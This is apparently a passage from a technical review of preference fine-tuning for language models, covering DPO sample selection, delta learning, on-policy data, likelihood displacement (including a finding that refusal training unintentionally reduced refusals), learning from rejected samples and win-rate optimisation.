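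These results have two limits. To hold the gap constant while improving the chosen samples, Pan, Cai and colleagues also had to improve the rejected ones, so the 7.1 to 8.7 points measure the effect of improving both. The effect also depends on the benchmark, as better chosen samples add only about 2 points on the other three tests. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge answers, and the reward model that defined the tiers probably favors some of the same qualities.

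### Best against worst and best against random

Developers often sample several answers to a prompt, take the best as the chosen sample, and reject either the worst or a random one of the others. If the answers' scores are normally distributed, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, the worst is 1.42 below it, and a random one of the remaining seven is 0.20 below it. Rejecting a random answer instead of the worst therefore cuts the average gap between the chosen and rejected samples from 2.85 to 1.63 standard deviations without changing the chosen sample.

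Pan, Cai and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues compared the two schemes and found similar performance on several tasks. This fits the small effect of the gap in Pan, Cai and colleagues' own experiment. Sampling more answers, however, improves the chosen sample, and the best of sixteen averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

### The delta learning hypothesis

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a model can learn a good deal from answers worse than its own, which would mean that the quality of the chosen samples is not decisive. It hypothesizes that there are natural preference pairs for which supervised fine-tuning on the chosen samples fails to help the model or harms it, yet preference training on the pairs makes the model better than those samples.

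Their simplest test defines quality as the number of section headers in bold type. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averages 5.9 headers per answer before training.

| Training | Headers per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on answers with 3 headers | 4.4 |
| Supervised, on answers with 2 headers | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headers over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headers over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headers over 3 | 6.1 |

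Supervised training moves the model towards the examples, while DPO moves it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected samples. The pairs contain no example of when to stop adding headers, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into one. The ratio formula predicts this kind of overshoot. If header counts followed Poisson distributions (a standard model for counts) with means of 3 for the chosen samples, 2 for the rejected ones and 5.9 for the reference model, the optimal policy would average 8.9 headers at β = 1 and 340 at β = 0.1.

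In a second test, on general quality, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The chosen samples were the model's ordinary output, so they were no better than what it already produced. This training raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while supervised training on the same answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 is too small to be convincing alone, but the three results are ordered as the hypothesis predicts.

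### Training an 8B model on a 3B model's answers

The large-scale run also began with Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The original Tülu 3 recipe collects answers from strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and uses GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but removed the strong models and the judge. They generated every chosen sample with Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which gave 264,806 pairs. Generating them took about 6% of the original computation.

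The trained model averaged 63.4 over eleven benchmarks, compared with 57.2 before training and 63.0 with the original Tülu 3 data. GPT-4o had rated the chosen samples in the original data higher than those in the recipe, at 4.44 out of 5 against 3.98. When Geng and colleagues applied the recipe to OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the model averaged 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 it reached with the developers' own preference data.

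Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the starting model, but it is much better at some tasks and much worse at others.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen samples | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
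| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 61.2 | 31.5 | 62.0 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 69.2 | 57.6 | 69.4 |

The average gain is 2.6 points on the four benchmarks where Qwen is weaker than the starting model and 8.1 points on the other seven, three of which the table omits. The gain in mathematics may therefore come from imitating a model that is better at mathematics. The results on IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 are stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because the trained model scores far higher than both the starting model and the model that generated its chosen samples.

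Sample pairs from weaker models give cleaner evidence, though the gains are smaller. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B generated the chosen samples and the 0.5B model generated the rejected ones, the tuned model's average score rose from 57.2 to 59.3, even though the 1.5B model averages only 45.8. The tuned model's GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, while the 1.5B model scores 66.2.

### Why two weak teachers can help

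Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. The task is to classify random points in a high-dimensional space by which side of a plane they fall on. The direction perpendicular to this plane represents the correct rule, and each classifier has its own direction. The larger the angle between the two directions, the more points the classifier gets wrong. A classifier is right 80% of the time at 36°, 70% at 54° and 60% at 72°.

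Let the 80% classifier be the student and the other two its teachers. Both teachers label each point, and training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's label:

1. Where the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the point has no effect.
2. Averaged over all points, the update moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's direction, with both scaled to length 1.
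3. The part of this difference that lies along the correct direction is cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.28. It is positive because one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are.
4. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. These do harm mainly when they line up with the student's own error, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

In this example, Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs improve the student.

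The improvement can be tiny, however. If all three errors are exactly perpendicular, the student peaks at 80.2%, then falls towards 57% with further training, below both teachers. If the teachers instead err in the same direction, most of their error cancels in the subtraction and the student can reach 87%. This suggests pairing models that make similar mistakes, such as two sizes from one family, as Geng and colleagues did for their large-scale datasets.

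### When the gap fails to help

To find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected samples has to be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair generated the chosen samples. Performance rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen samples helped until they roughly matched the starting model's level, but added little beyond that. The dataset with chosen samples from the 1.5B model improved performance less than its gap predicted, probably because that model was so far below the starting model.

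Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72B model generated the chosen samples and the 32B or 14B model generated the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that the training made good behaviour less likely, since even the rejected samples were much better than the starting model's answers.

The model that wrote the preferred responses can also be better on average but worse in one respect. Training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs cut the average score on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 2.5 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, and Geng and colleagues conjecture that the pairs taught this weakness. That can't be the full explanation, because training on pairs from Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though the 3B model resists jailbreaks better.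 The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts, which all three datasets share, may be partly responsible.

Later results give less support for using a single pair of models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on preference pairs from one combination of models at a time, and separately on a mixed preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B. The mixed dataset raised the average over seven benchmarks by 3.18 points. Pairs that preferred OLMo 2 32B to 1B raised it by 1.32, Qwen3 4B to 0.6B by 0.15, and Qwen3 32B to 0.6B by 0.17. The last result counts against the idea that gap size predicts the gain, because a 32B model should write far better answers than a 0.6B one. When a different model writes each side of the pair, the policy may simply learn to tell the models apart.

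### How Olmo 3 uses the idea

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, where several of Geng's co-authors work. Its developers found that further supervised training on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made the model worse. They then used such traces as chosen samples, paired them with deliberately poor answers, and got a useful training signal from DPO.

The chosen samples in *Olmo 3* come from a strong model, unlike those in the original experiment, so it does not test whether weak ones suffice. It takes from delta learning the idea that samples no longer worth imitating can still be useful in a comparison. *Olmo 3* also recommends making the rejected samples as bad as possible. This goes further than the evidence from Geng and colleagues, whose gains levelled off once the quality gap between chosen and rejected samples was moderately large.

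### Whether the two findings conflict

The starting model cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups used the same one. It scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2 in one study and 12.2% in the other.

The results on the gap between the compared samples are compatible. Geng and colleagues found that the gap matters only up to a threshold. Pan, Cai and colleagues found almost no effect, but their smallest gap was 1.34 on the reward model's scale, which may already be past that threshold. This can't be checked directly because the two studies measured the gap on scales with no common unit.

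The studies differ on the chosen samples. Pan, Cai and colleagues saw improvement up to the top tier, while Geng and colleagues saw it fade once the model writing them matched the starting model. Much of this difference comes from the measure. The first study's main figures are AlpacaEval 2 scores, while the second's are averages over eleven benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 is also the more sensitive measure within the second study, where going from 1.5B-over-0.5B pairs to 3B-over-1.5B pairs raised it from 15.8% to 36.1% but raised the eleven-benchmark average only from 59.3 to 63.4.

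The source of the samples may explain some of the rest. Pan, Cai and colleagues drew both samples from one mixed pool, and their top tier holds the answer that a reward model scored highest for each prompt. Geng and colleagues used one model's answers as the chosen samples, without selecting among them, and a smaller model's from the same family as the rejected ones. Picking the best answer for each prompt should favour the qualities that AlpacaEval's judge rewards. But a judge also picked the best answers in the original Tülu 3 data, and training on that data gave 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, below the 36.1% from unselected Qwen answers.

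A trained model can score well above the model that produced its chosen samples, contrary to the claim by Pan, Cai and colleagues that those samples effectively set a "knowledge ceiling". Their best tier pairing reached 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues came within half a point of that with chosen samples from a model that scores 17.8%, though they used six times as many pairs. A ceiling may still exist for factual knowledge, since recall on PopQA rose by only 2 points.

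Together, the two studies support making the chosen samples at least as good as the model's own outputs and clearly better than the rejected ones. Improving the chosen samples further makes most sense when the goal is to score well with a judge.

### The case for on-policy samples

The pairs in these experiments mostly came from other models. The best-known argument for using the model's own samples comes from an earlier paper, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which varied how out of date the samples were when the policy learned from them.

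In one of Tajwar and colleagues' tasks, shorter answers earned more reward, so the reference model rarely wrote the best answers. Policies trained on fresher samples improved faster and ended up writing shorter answers. In another task, the ideal length was the dataset's average of 203 tokens, which the reference model already produced often, and freshness made little difference. DPO trained on new pairs, which the policy kept writing and a reward model ranked, beat DPO trained on a fixed dataset in the first task and roughly tied with it in the second. Fresher samples also gave higher reward when they trained Pythia 1.4B on more realistic preference data.

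The fresh samples added no new human judgements, because the reward model was trained on the same fixed preferences. Their advantage is that they cover answers outside the original data. As a policy learns to write shorter answers, for example, it begins to produce some that are shorter than any in that data, and the reward model can rank those too. A policy trained on fixed pairs has to extrapolate. The model with 81 headers shows how far extrapolation can go, and a judge that was given such answers during training could have marked them down.

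### Where on-policy samples help less

Whether a model's own samples are useful depends on the model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found on-policy pairs about three times as effective as fixed ones for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper's proposed explanation is that diverse answers help in a first stage of training, while the model is still acquiring the preferences, and high-quality answers help in a second stage, when it refines them.

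This seems to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who saw the largest benefit when good answers were rare. But length changes gradually, so almost every batch in their task contained an answer slightly shorter than the rest. If a model's samples contain no such intermediate steps towards a good answer, ranking them won't provide any, but answers from other models can.

Pan, Cai and colleagues mixed the two sources. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the starting model generated eight answers per prompt and the reward model selected the best. If this answer outscored the existing chosen sample, it became the new chosen sample and the old one became the rejected sample. Otherwise it replaced the rejected sample. With best-over-low pairs, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when 10% of the prompts were used and to 39.2% when 20% were used, while TruthfulQA fell by about 2 points.

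With lower-quality pairs the gain was much smaller, and the paper probably overstates it. The mixed datasets scored 27.7% and 27.4%, which the paper compares with a baseline of 25.8%, a figure that matches its result for low-over-worst pairs. But the mixed datasets' reward scores match those of medium-over-worst pairs, which reached 26.7% without any on-policy samples. Compared with that result, the gain is at most 1 point.

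Replacing a tenth of the data produced the 5-point gain on the better pairs, which is larger than any gain Pan, Cai and colleagues got from changing the rejected tier. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the writer, because the procedure can also improve the chosen sample and usually changes the gap. The starting model wrote all the samples before training began, so they were on-policy only at the start.

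### Random and self-judged pairs

Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, generated all the samples with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and varied how they selected the pairs. They first used problems that consisted of a long chain of additions and subtractions. Each pair had a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one. In one version, they picked both at random. In the other, the model judged its own answers, and the researchers paired the highest-ranked correct answer with the lowest-ranked incorrect one.

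| Training | Correct on a single attempt | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 51.5% |
| Supervised, on correct answers | 30.2% | 73.0% |
| DPO, random pairs | 29.6% | 60.5% |
| DPO, self-judged pairs | 34.9% | 62.0% |

Self-judging added 5.4 points on a single attempt and 1.5 points, or three of the 200 test problems, within eight attempts. With random pairs, accuracy stopped improving halfway through training, although the margin kept growing. Self-judging changed both the chosen and the rejected samples, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Both versions of DPO also solved far fewer problems within eight attempts than supervised training did.

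A second experiment used 2,302 GSM8K questions that the model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. Both answers in every pair came from that model and were correct, so they differed only in how well they were written. Training on random pairs left test accuracy essentially unchanged (67.8% before, 67.7% after). Similarly, the header count had not changed in the earlier experiment when both responses in a pair had three headers. Accuracy rose to 75.5% when the larger Qwen3-30B ranked the pairs and to 69.3% when the model ranked them itself. Supervised training on correct answers reached only 68.1%, so most of the gain with the larger judge came from comparing answers.

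The self-judged result may be luck, because the model's rankings on these questions were, on average, negatively correlated with the larger judge's (mean rank correlation −0.20). Unreliable labels also make the KL penalty more important. Training on self-judged pairs from easier arithmetic problems that the model always solved cut accuracy on the harder test from 10.6% to 5.1% at β = 0.1 but raised it to 13.6% at β = 5. Hiss and colleagues attribute this to noise in the self-judged pairs.

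The gain on GSM8K also depended on the starting model. Training the instruction-tuned version of the same model on pairs ranked by Qwen3-30B raised accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.4%. Instruction tuning may have already taught this version some of what the base model learned from well-written answers.

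## Why good outputs can lose probability during training

DPO's loss falls as the margin between the chosen and rejected samples widens, even if the chosen sample becomes less likely. Suppose both answers in a pair start with a log-probability of −100, and training moves the chosen one to −110 and the rejected one to −125. The margin grows by 15, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.201, although the policy is now far less likely to write the chosen answer.

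In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen samples falls while the loss also falls. Since probabilities sum to one, other outputs must become more likely. Displacement is *benign* if those outputs are as good as the chosen sample and *catastrophic* if they are much worse.

### Where the lost probability can go

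If a reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the data only ever prefer A to B, then policies with probabilities (0.6, 0.03, 0.37) and (0.02, 0.001, 0.979) have the same DPO loss, because both make A 20 times as probable as B. The second policy lowers the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.02 and almost always writes C, which never appeared in the data.

A full KL penalty would count the change in C, but the DPO loss contains only the answers in the pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as any answer in it, the optimal policy for this objective gives every answer in the dataset at most 1/e (37%) of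 its reference probability. The penalty on an answer is proportional to t log t, where t = π/π_ref, which is lowest at t = 1/e. Above that level, moving probability to the outside answer reduces the penalty without lowering the reward. The proof concerns optimal policies, so it doesn't show that training reaches them.

Experiments have measured large falls in probability. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained the small model Pythia-410M on human comparisons of chatbot answers. Log-probability fell on average by 11.9 for chosen samples, 26.4 for rejected samples and 27.6 for unrelated answers, while it rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely output. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, 99.63% of the chosen samples that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes.

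### Similar answers

Razin and colleagues attribute the fall in probability to parameters that different answers share. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token. Training on a pair of one-token answers moves the context vector along the difference between the two token vectors, which also changes the scores of all the other tokens.

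A one-dimensional example shows the effect, with token vectors of +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the context vector by −1 − (−2) = +1, towards Yes. The score of Yes rises by 1, while the scores of No and Never fall by 1 and 2. No becomes more likely relative to Never, as intended, but Yes becomes more likely relative to both.

The same thing happened in real models prompted to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. Training OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised that of "No" and "Never". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" also removed nearly all the probability of "Yes", but the tokens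 that gained were harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

For longer answers, the analysis leads to a similarity score, H_w · H_l − |H_w|², where H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's context vectors over the chosen and rejected answers. Training on pairs with high scores should make the chosen answers lose probability. Razin and colleagues ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs. The chosen answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits separating the two answers, a measure from earlier work, was not a useful predictor. However, high-scoring pairs also tend to have longer rejected answers, so this test does not separate the effect of similarity from that of length.

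### Safety training that reduced refusals

The most worrying result came from training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better. The models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. For those pairs, a reward model picked the better answer.

DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training rewarded only refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

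Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores. This prevented the drop and raised refusals more than adding a likelihood term for the chosen samples did, but it discarded most of the data. The filter still worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score low, so a developer could also try selecting such pairs directly from the judge's labels.

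### Rejected answers that were already improbable

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start from what happens when training pushes an output down. Suppose each answer has its own score, and one small gradient step of size η lowers log π(y_l). The step adds η · π(y) to the score of every other answer y, so the likeliest answers gain most. After rescaling, the log-probability of y changes by

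η · [π(y) + π(y_l) − S],

where S is the sum of all the squared probabilities.

In the three-answer example, S is 0.38, so pushing B down from 0.3 raises A, because the bracket is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.38 = +0.12. Suppose instead that B starts at 0.01 and the other two share the rest in the same proportion. The bracket is then −0.29 for A and +0.14 for C, so the same step lowers A and raises only C, the most likely answer. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. It implies that the dangerous rejected samples are those the policy would hardly ever write, which are common when other models supplied the pairs.

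They tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters by tracking the probabilities of many answers during DPO, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these probabilities fell. They also recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answer. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63, so the model had become much more confident, though not necessarily in good answers.

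Their remedy is to run supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected samples before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against one fine-tuned only on chosen samples. After four passes of DPO on each, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. When Mouiche and Bahi repeated the fine-tuning step, the chosen samples still fell by 12.2, but unrelated answers fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6.

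The squeezing effect can't explain the No and Never experiment by itself. When each answer is a single token, pushing one up and the other down has opposite side effects on the remaining tokens, which cancel, so the chosen token would always gain if every token had its own independent score. In longer answers the two texts diverge, so the side effects occur in different contexts and no longer cancel. The refusal experiment also counts against squeezing as the only cause, because the models wrote the rejected samples themselves, so those samples were not improbable when training began.

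Results from Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO also support this explanation. The method weakens the push on a rejected answer only once its tokens have become improbable. With it, the chosen samples gained 1.2 instead of losing 11.9. They still lost 10.6 with a method that weakened the push on all rejected answers equally. The two explanations can also both apply. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that, when GRPO trains a model to use tools, correct answers can lose probability if the incorrect ones are both improbable and similar to them.

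### Preferences that spread probability out

Won and colleagues attribute the loss to the preference data as a whole rather than to particular pairs. They take the ratio π*/π_ref, rescale it to sum to one, and treat it as a distribution that describes what the model learns from the preferences. They argue that if this distribution has higher entropy than the reference model, training spreads probability more evenly. The chosen samples then lose probability because they usually lie near the reference model's peaks. They predict displacement when the preferences depend on many qualities at once, such as style, helpfulness and safety, but not when they depend on factual correctness.

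On UltraFeedback, they estimated an entropy of 464 to 696 for this distribution, depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference model, and the probability of the chosen samples did fall. They found the same pattern on a second instruction dataset. They did not report a matching test on low-entropy preferences, which would be a better check of the explanation.

The link between entropy and spreading is also weaker than the argument implies. In the first three-answer example, π*/π_ref is proportional to (4, 2, 1), which has an entropy of 0.96 after rescaling to sum to 1. The reference model's entropy is higher, at 1.03, so by that argument the policy should become more concentrated. Instead, the policy moves from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.42, 0.32, 0.26), and its entropy rises to 1.08.

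Some loss is also expected for a simpler reason. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that when the chosen samples follow the reference model's distribution, their average change in log-probability is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative for every policy except the reference model itself.

Even the exact DPO optimum can show displacement. In the three-answer example, the chosen samples follow the distribution (0.28, 0.33, 0.39), and their average log-probability is lower under the optimal policy, by 0.025 at β = 1 and by 0.36 at β = 0.5. This drop is correct behavior, because C, the worst answer, is the most common chosen sample, and a better policy should produce it less often.

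### When a lower likelihood helps

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked for the most useful likelihood of the chosen samples. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related losses, and compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and others. The best results came at middling likelihoods. Models with lower likelihoods wrote more varied text, while those with higher likelihoods answered factual questions better.

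Won and colleagues found a similar split with DPO-PG, a method they designed to raise the likelihood of chosen samples but not rejected ones. DPO-PG scored 24.0% on Arena-Hard after training on one dataset, while DPO scored 25.4% to 30.0% at four values of β. After training on another dataset, DPO-PG scored 19.6%, within DPO's range of 18.5% to 23.4%. DPO-PG did better than DPO on a set of eight question-answering tests.

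A loss of likelihood is hardest to defend in mathematics and reasoning. As *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, only a few answers are correct in these tasks, and several papers found that DPO tends to make models worse at them. The loss is easier to defend in open-ended writing, where a chosen answer has many good alternatives. A chosen answer's total log-probability can also exaggerate the change, because *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to a few outlier tokens.

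Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that the fall in probability has gone too far. One is that entropy over the ten likeliest next tokens rises at first and then starts to drop. They suggest that by then other tokens have become more likely than those of the chosen answers. For DPO, win probability often peaked at this turning point. The other is a decline in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes the output more random. Both can be monitored without a judge, but the evidence for them is a correlation across training runs, scored by one private reward model.

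### Changing the loss

The most common remedy adds supervised training on the chosen sample, so the loss becomes L_DPO − α log π(y_w|x). Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the added term easily outweighs DPO. DPO raises the chosen sample's log-probability with a weight of at most β, so at β = 0.1 and α = 1 the added term is at least ten times as strong. DPO's weight also shrinks as the margin grows, while the added term's weight stays at α.

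DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty only when the chosen sample's probability falls below its reference probability. It subtracts λ · max(0, −r_w) inside the logistic function, where r_w is the chosen sample's implicit reward. In the opening example, r_w is −1 and the rejected sample's reward is −2.5. With λ = 5, the input to the logistic function drops from 1.5 to −3.5, and the loss rises from 0.20 to 3.53. But Cho and colleagues point out that the policy can still offset the penalty by lowering the rejected sample's probability further.

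The same paper's method, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), removes most of the incentive to suppress the rejected sample. It replaces π_θ(y_l|x) in the loss with the mixture λπ_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x). At λ = 0.5, the mixture never drops below half the reference probability, so reducing the rejected sample's probability from its reference value to zero improves the log-ratio by only ln 2, or about 0.69. For a single pair whose loss never rises during training, this guarantees that the chosen sample keeps at least half its reference probability. The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole dataset, where the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises. For long answers, whose log-probabilities change by tens of units, the small bound also means that BDPO learns mostly from the chosen samples.

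Cho and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models:

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO leads in every column, but by small amounts. Each setting was run once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so the share of prompts answered correctly has a standard error of about 2 points.

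SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, instead replaces t log t in the penalty with ½(log t)², which is lowest when an answer keeps its reference probability. In effect, β grows as the chosen sample becomes less likely. In the summarisation experiment, DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO prevented this decline, with a win rate that stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, but its model was hardly better than the starting model.

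### Learning from rejected samples alone

In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind tested whether a model could learn with no chosen samples at all. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, introduced PMPO, which treats accepted and rejected samples as separate terms. With rejected samples only, it maximises

−E[log π(y|x)] − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π),

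where the average is over rejected samples. The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. It averages over what the reference model writes, so it penalises the policy for abandoning any output that was common before.

Apart from a constant, the objective is the sum over all answers of [βπ_ref(y) − π_l(y)] · log π(y). If every bracket is positive, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its bracket. If any bracket is negative, the objective grows without limit as that answer's probability approaches zero, so nothing in the objective prevents the collapse. The brackets add up to β − 1, so they can all be positive only if β exceeds 1. With π_ref = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and π_l = (0.12, 0.27, 0.61), β has to exceed 1.22. At β = 2 the solution is (0.28, 0.33, 0.39), which is the distribution of the chosen samples, although the method never used them.

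Experiments support this. On simulated control tasks, learning from rejected actions alone needed a penalty weight β above 1, while learning from accepted actions alone worked at every value from 0 to 2. Gemma 2B, a language model trained on its own answers after a reward model ranked them, also needed a strong penalty to learn stably from the rejected answers.

Rejected samples can be very informative when something else keeps the policy from changing too much. In a robot stacking task, imitating all 140,000 recorded episodes earned an average reward of 24. Adding a term for the good actions in 40,000 of them raised the reward to 26, adding one for the bad actions instead raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built this dataset to make the effect strong.

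## Training to beat a chosen opponent

A DPO loss can fall while a model's answers get worse, because the loss only measures margins on recorded pairs. Developers can instead reward the model directly for winning comparisons, but then they have to choose whose answers it should beat.

If an opponent answers prompts according to a distribution q, the policy's win rate against it is

W(π, q) = E[P(y beats y′ | x)],

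where x comes from the prompts of interest, y from the policy and y′ from the opponent. Any policy has a win rate of 50% against itself.

### Whether win rate is the only sound evaluation

Zhang and Ranganath argue that preference data alone cannot justify any other way of scoring a model. Their proof assumes that a score must meet two conditions. *Preference consistency* requires that, when there is one prompt and one fixed answer on each side, the score rises with the probability that the policy's answer wins. *Prevalence consistency* requires the score of a mixture of policies, prompts or opponents to be the weighted average of the scores of its parts.

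The proof for finitely many prompts and answers starts by writing each policy as a mixture of policies that always give the same answer to a given prompt. The prompt distribution and the opponent can be split in the same way. Averaging therefore reduces any score to the case of one prompt, one answer y and one opposing answer y′, where preference consistency makes the score h(P(y beats y′)) for some increasing function h. The overall score is the average of h(P), which is the ordinary win rate when h(P) = P.

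Preference consistency is hard to reject when pairwise labels are the only data. It treats a slight preference and a strong one the same if each is shared by 60% of judges, but pairwise labels don't record the strength of a preference.

Prevalence consistency is more open to dispute. Averaging over policies rules out credit for variety, so a model that tells ten good jokes can never outscore one that always tells the best of them. Averaging over prompts rules out judging a model by its worst category, though a developer might reasonably want to judge it that way for medical questions. Averaging over opponents rules out judging a policy by its hardest opponent, although some methods that Zhang and Ranganath class as win-rate optimisation do this.

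The choice of h can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model wins every comparison with probability 60%, while half of another model's answers win with probability 99% and the other half with probability 15%. The first model has the higher win rate, 60% against 57%. If h is the log-odds, the second model scores much higher on average, 1.43 against 0.41. RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model maximises the average log-odds.

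### When the opponent makes no difference

Under the Bradley-Terry model, answer y beats answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), which increases with r(y) for any y′. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer therefore has the best possible win rate against every opponent, and this holds for every increasing h.

The result holds only if the policy can give that answer every time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which it can't. Three answers have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and the policy must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. The policy earns the highest average reward by giving the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Yet a policy that always gives the third answer beats this mixture 50.5% of the time.

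The best choice now depends on the opponent too. Against an opponent that always gives the first answer, the third answer wins 67% of comparisons and the mixture wins 63%. Against an opponent that always gives the second answer, the mixture wins 23% and the third answer wins 18%. A KL penalty works like a soft version of such a restriction, so the opponent has some influence on the penalised optimum even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

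### Cyclic preferences

When preferences form a cycle, the opponent matters even without a restriction or a penalty. Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three styles, R, P and S. As in rock, paper, scissors, P beats R, S beats P and R beats S, each 90% of the time.

If the opponent always uses R, the best policy always uses P and wins 90% of comparisons, but that policy loses to S 90% of the time. Retraining against the latest winner doesn't help, because the policy cycles from P to S to R and back to P. If the opponent mixes the three styles equally, every style wins exactly half its comparisons, so training against that opponent doesn't favor any style. A slight excess of R in the mixture makes P the unique best response again.

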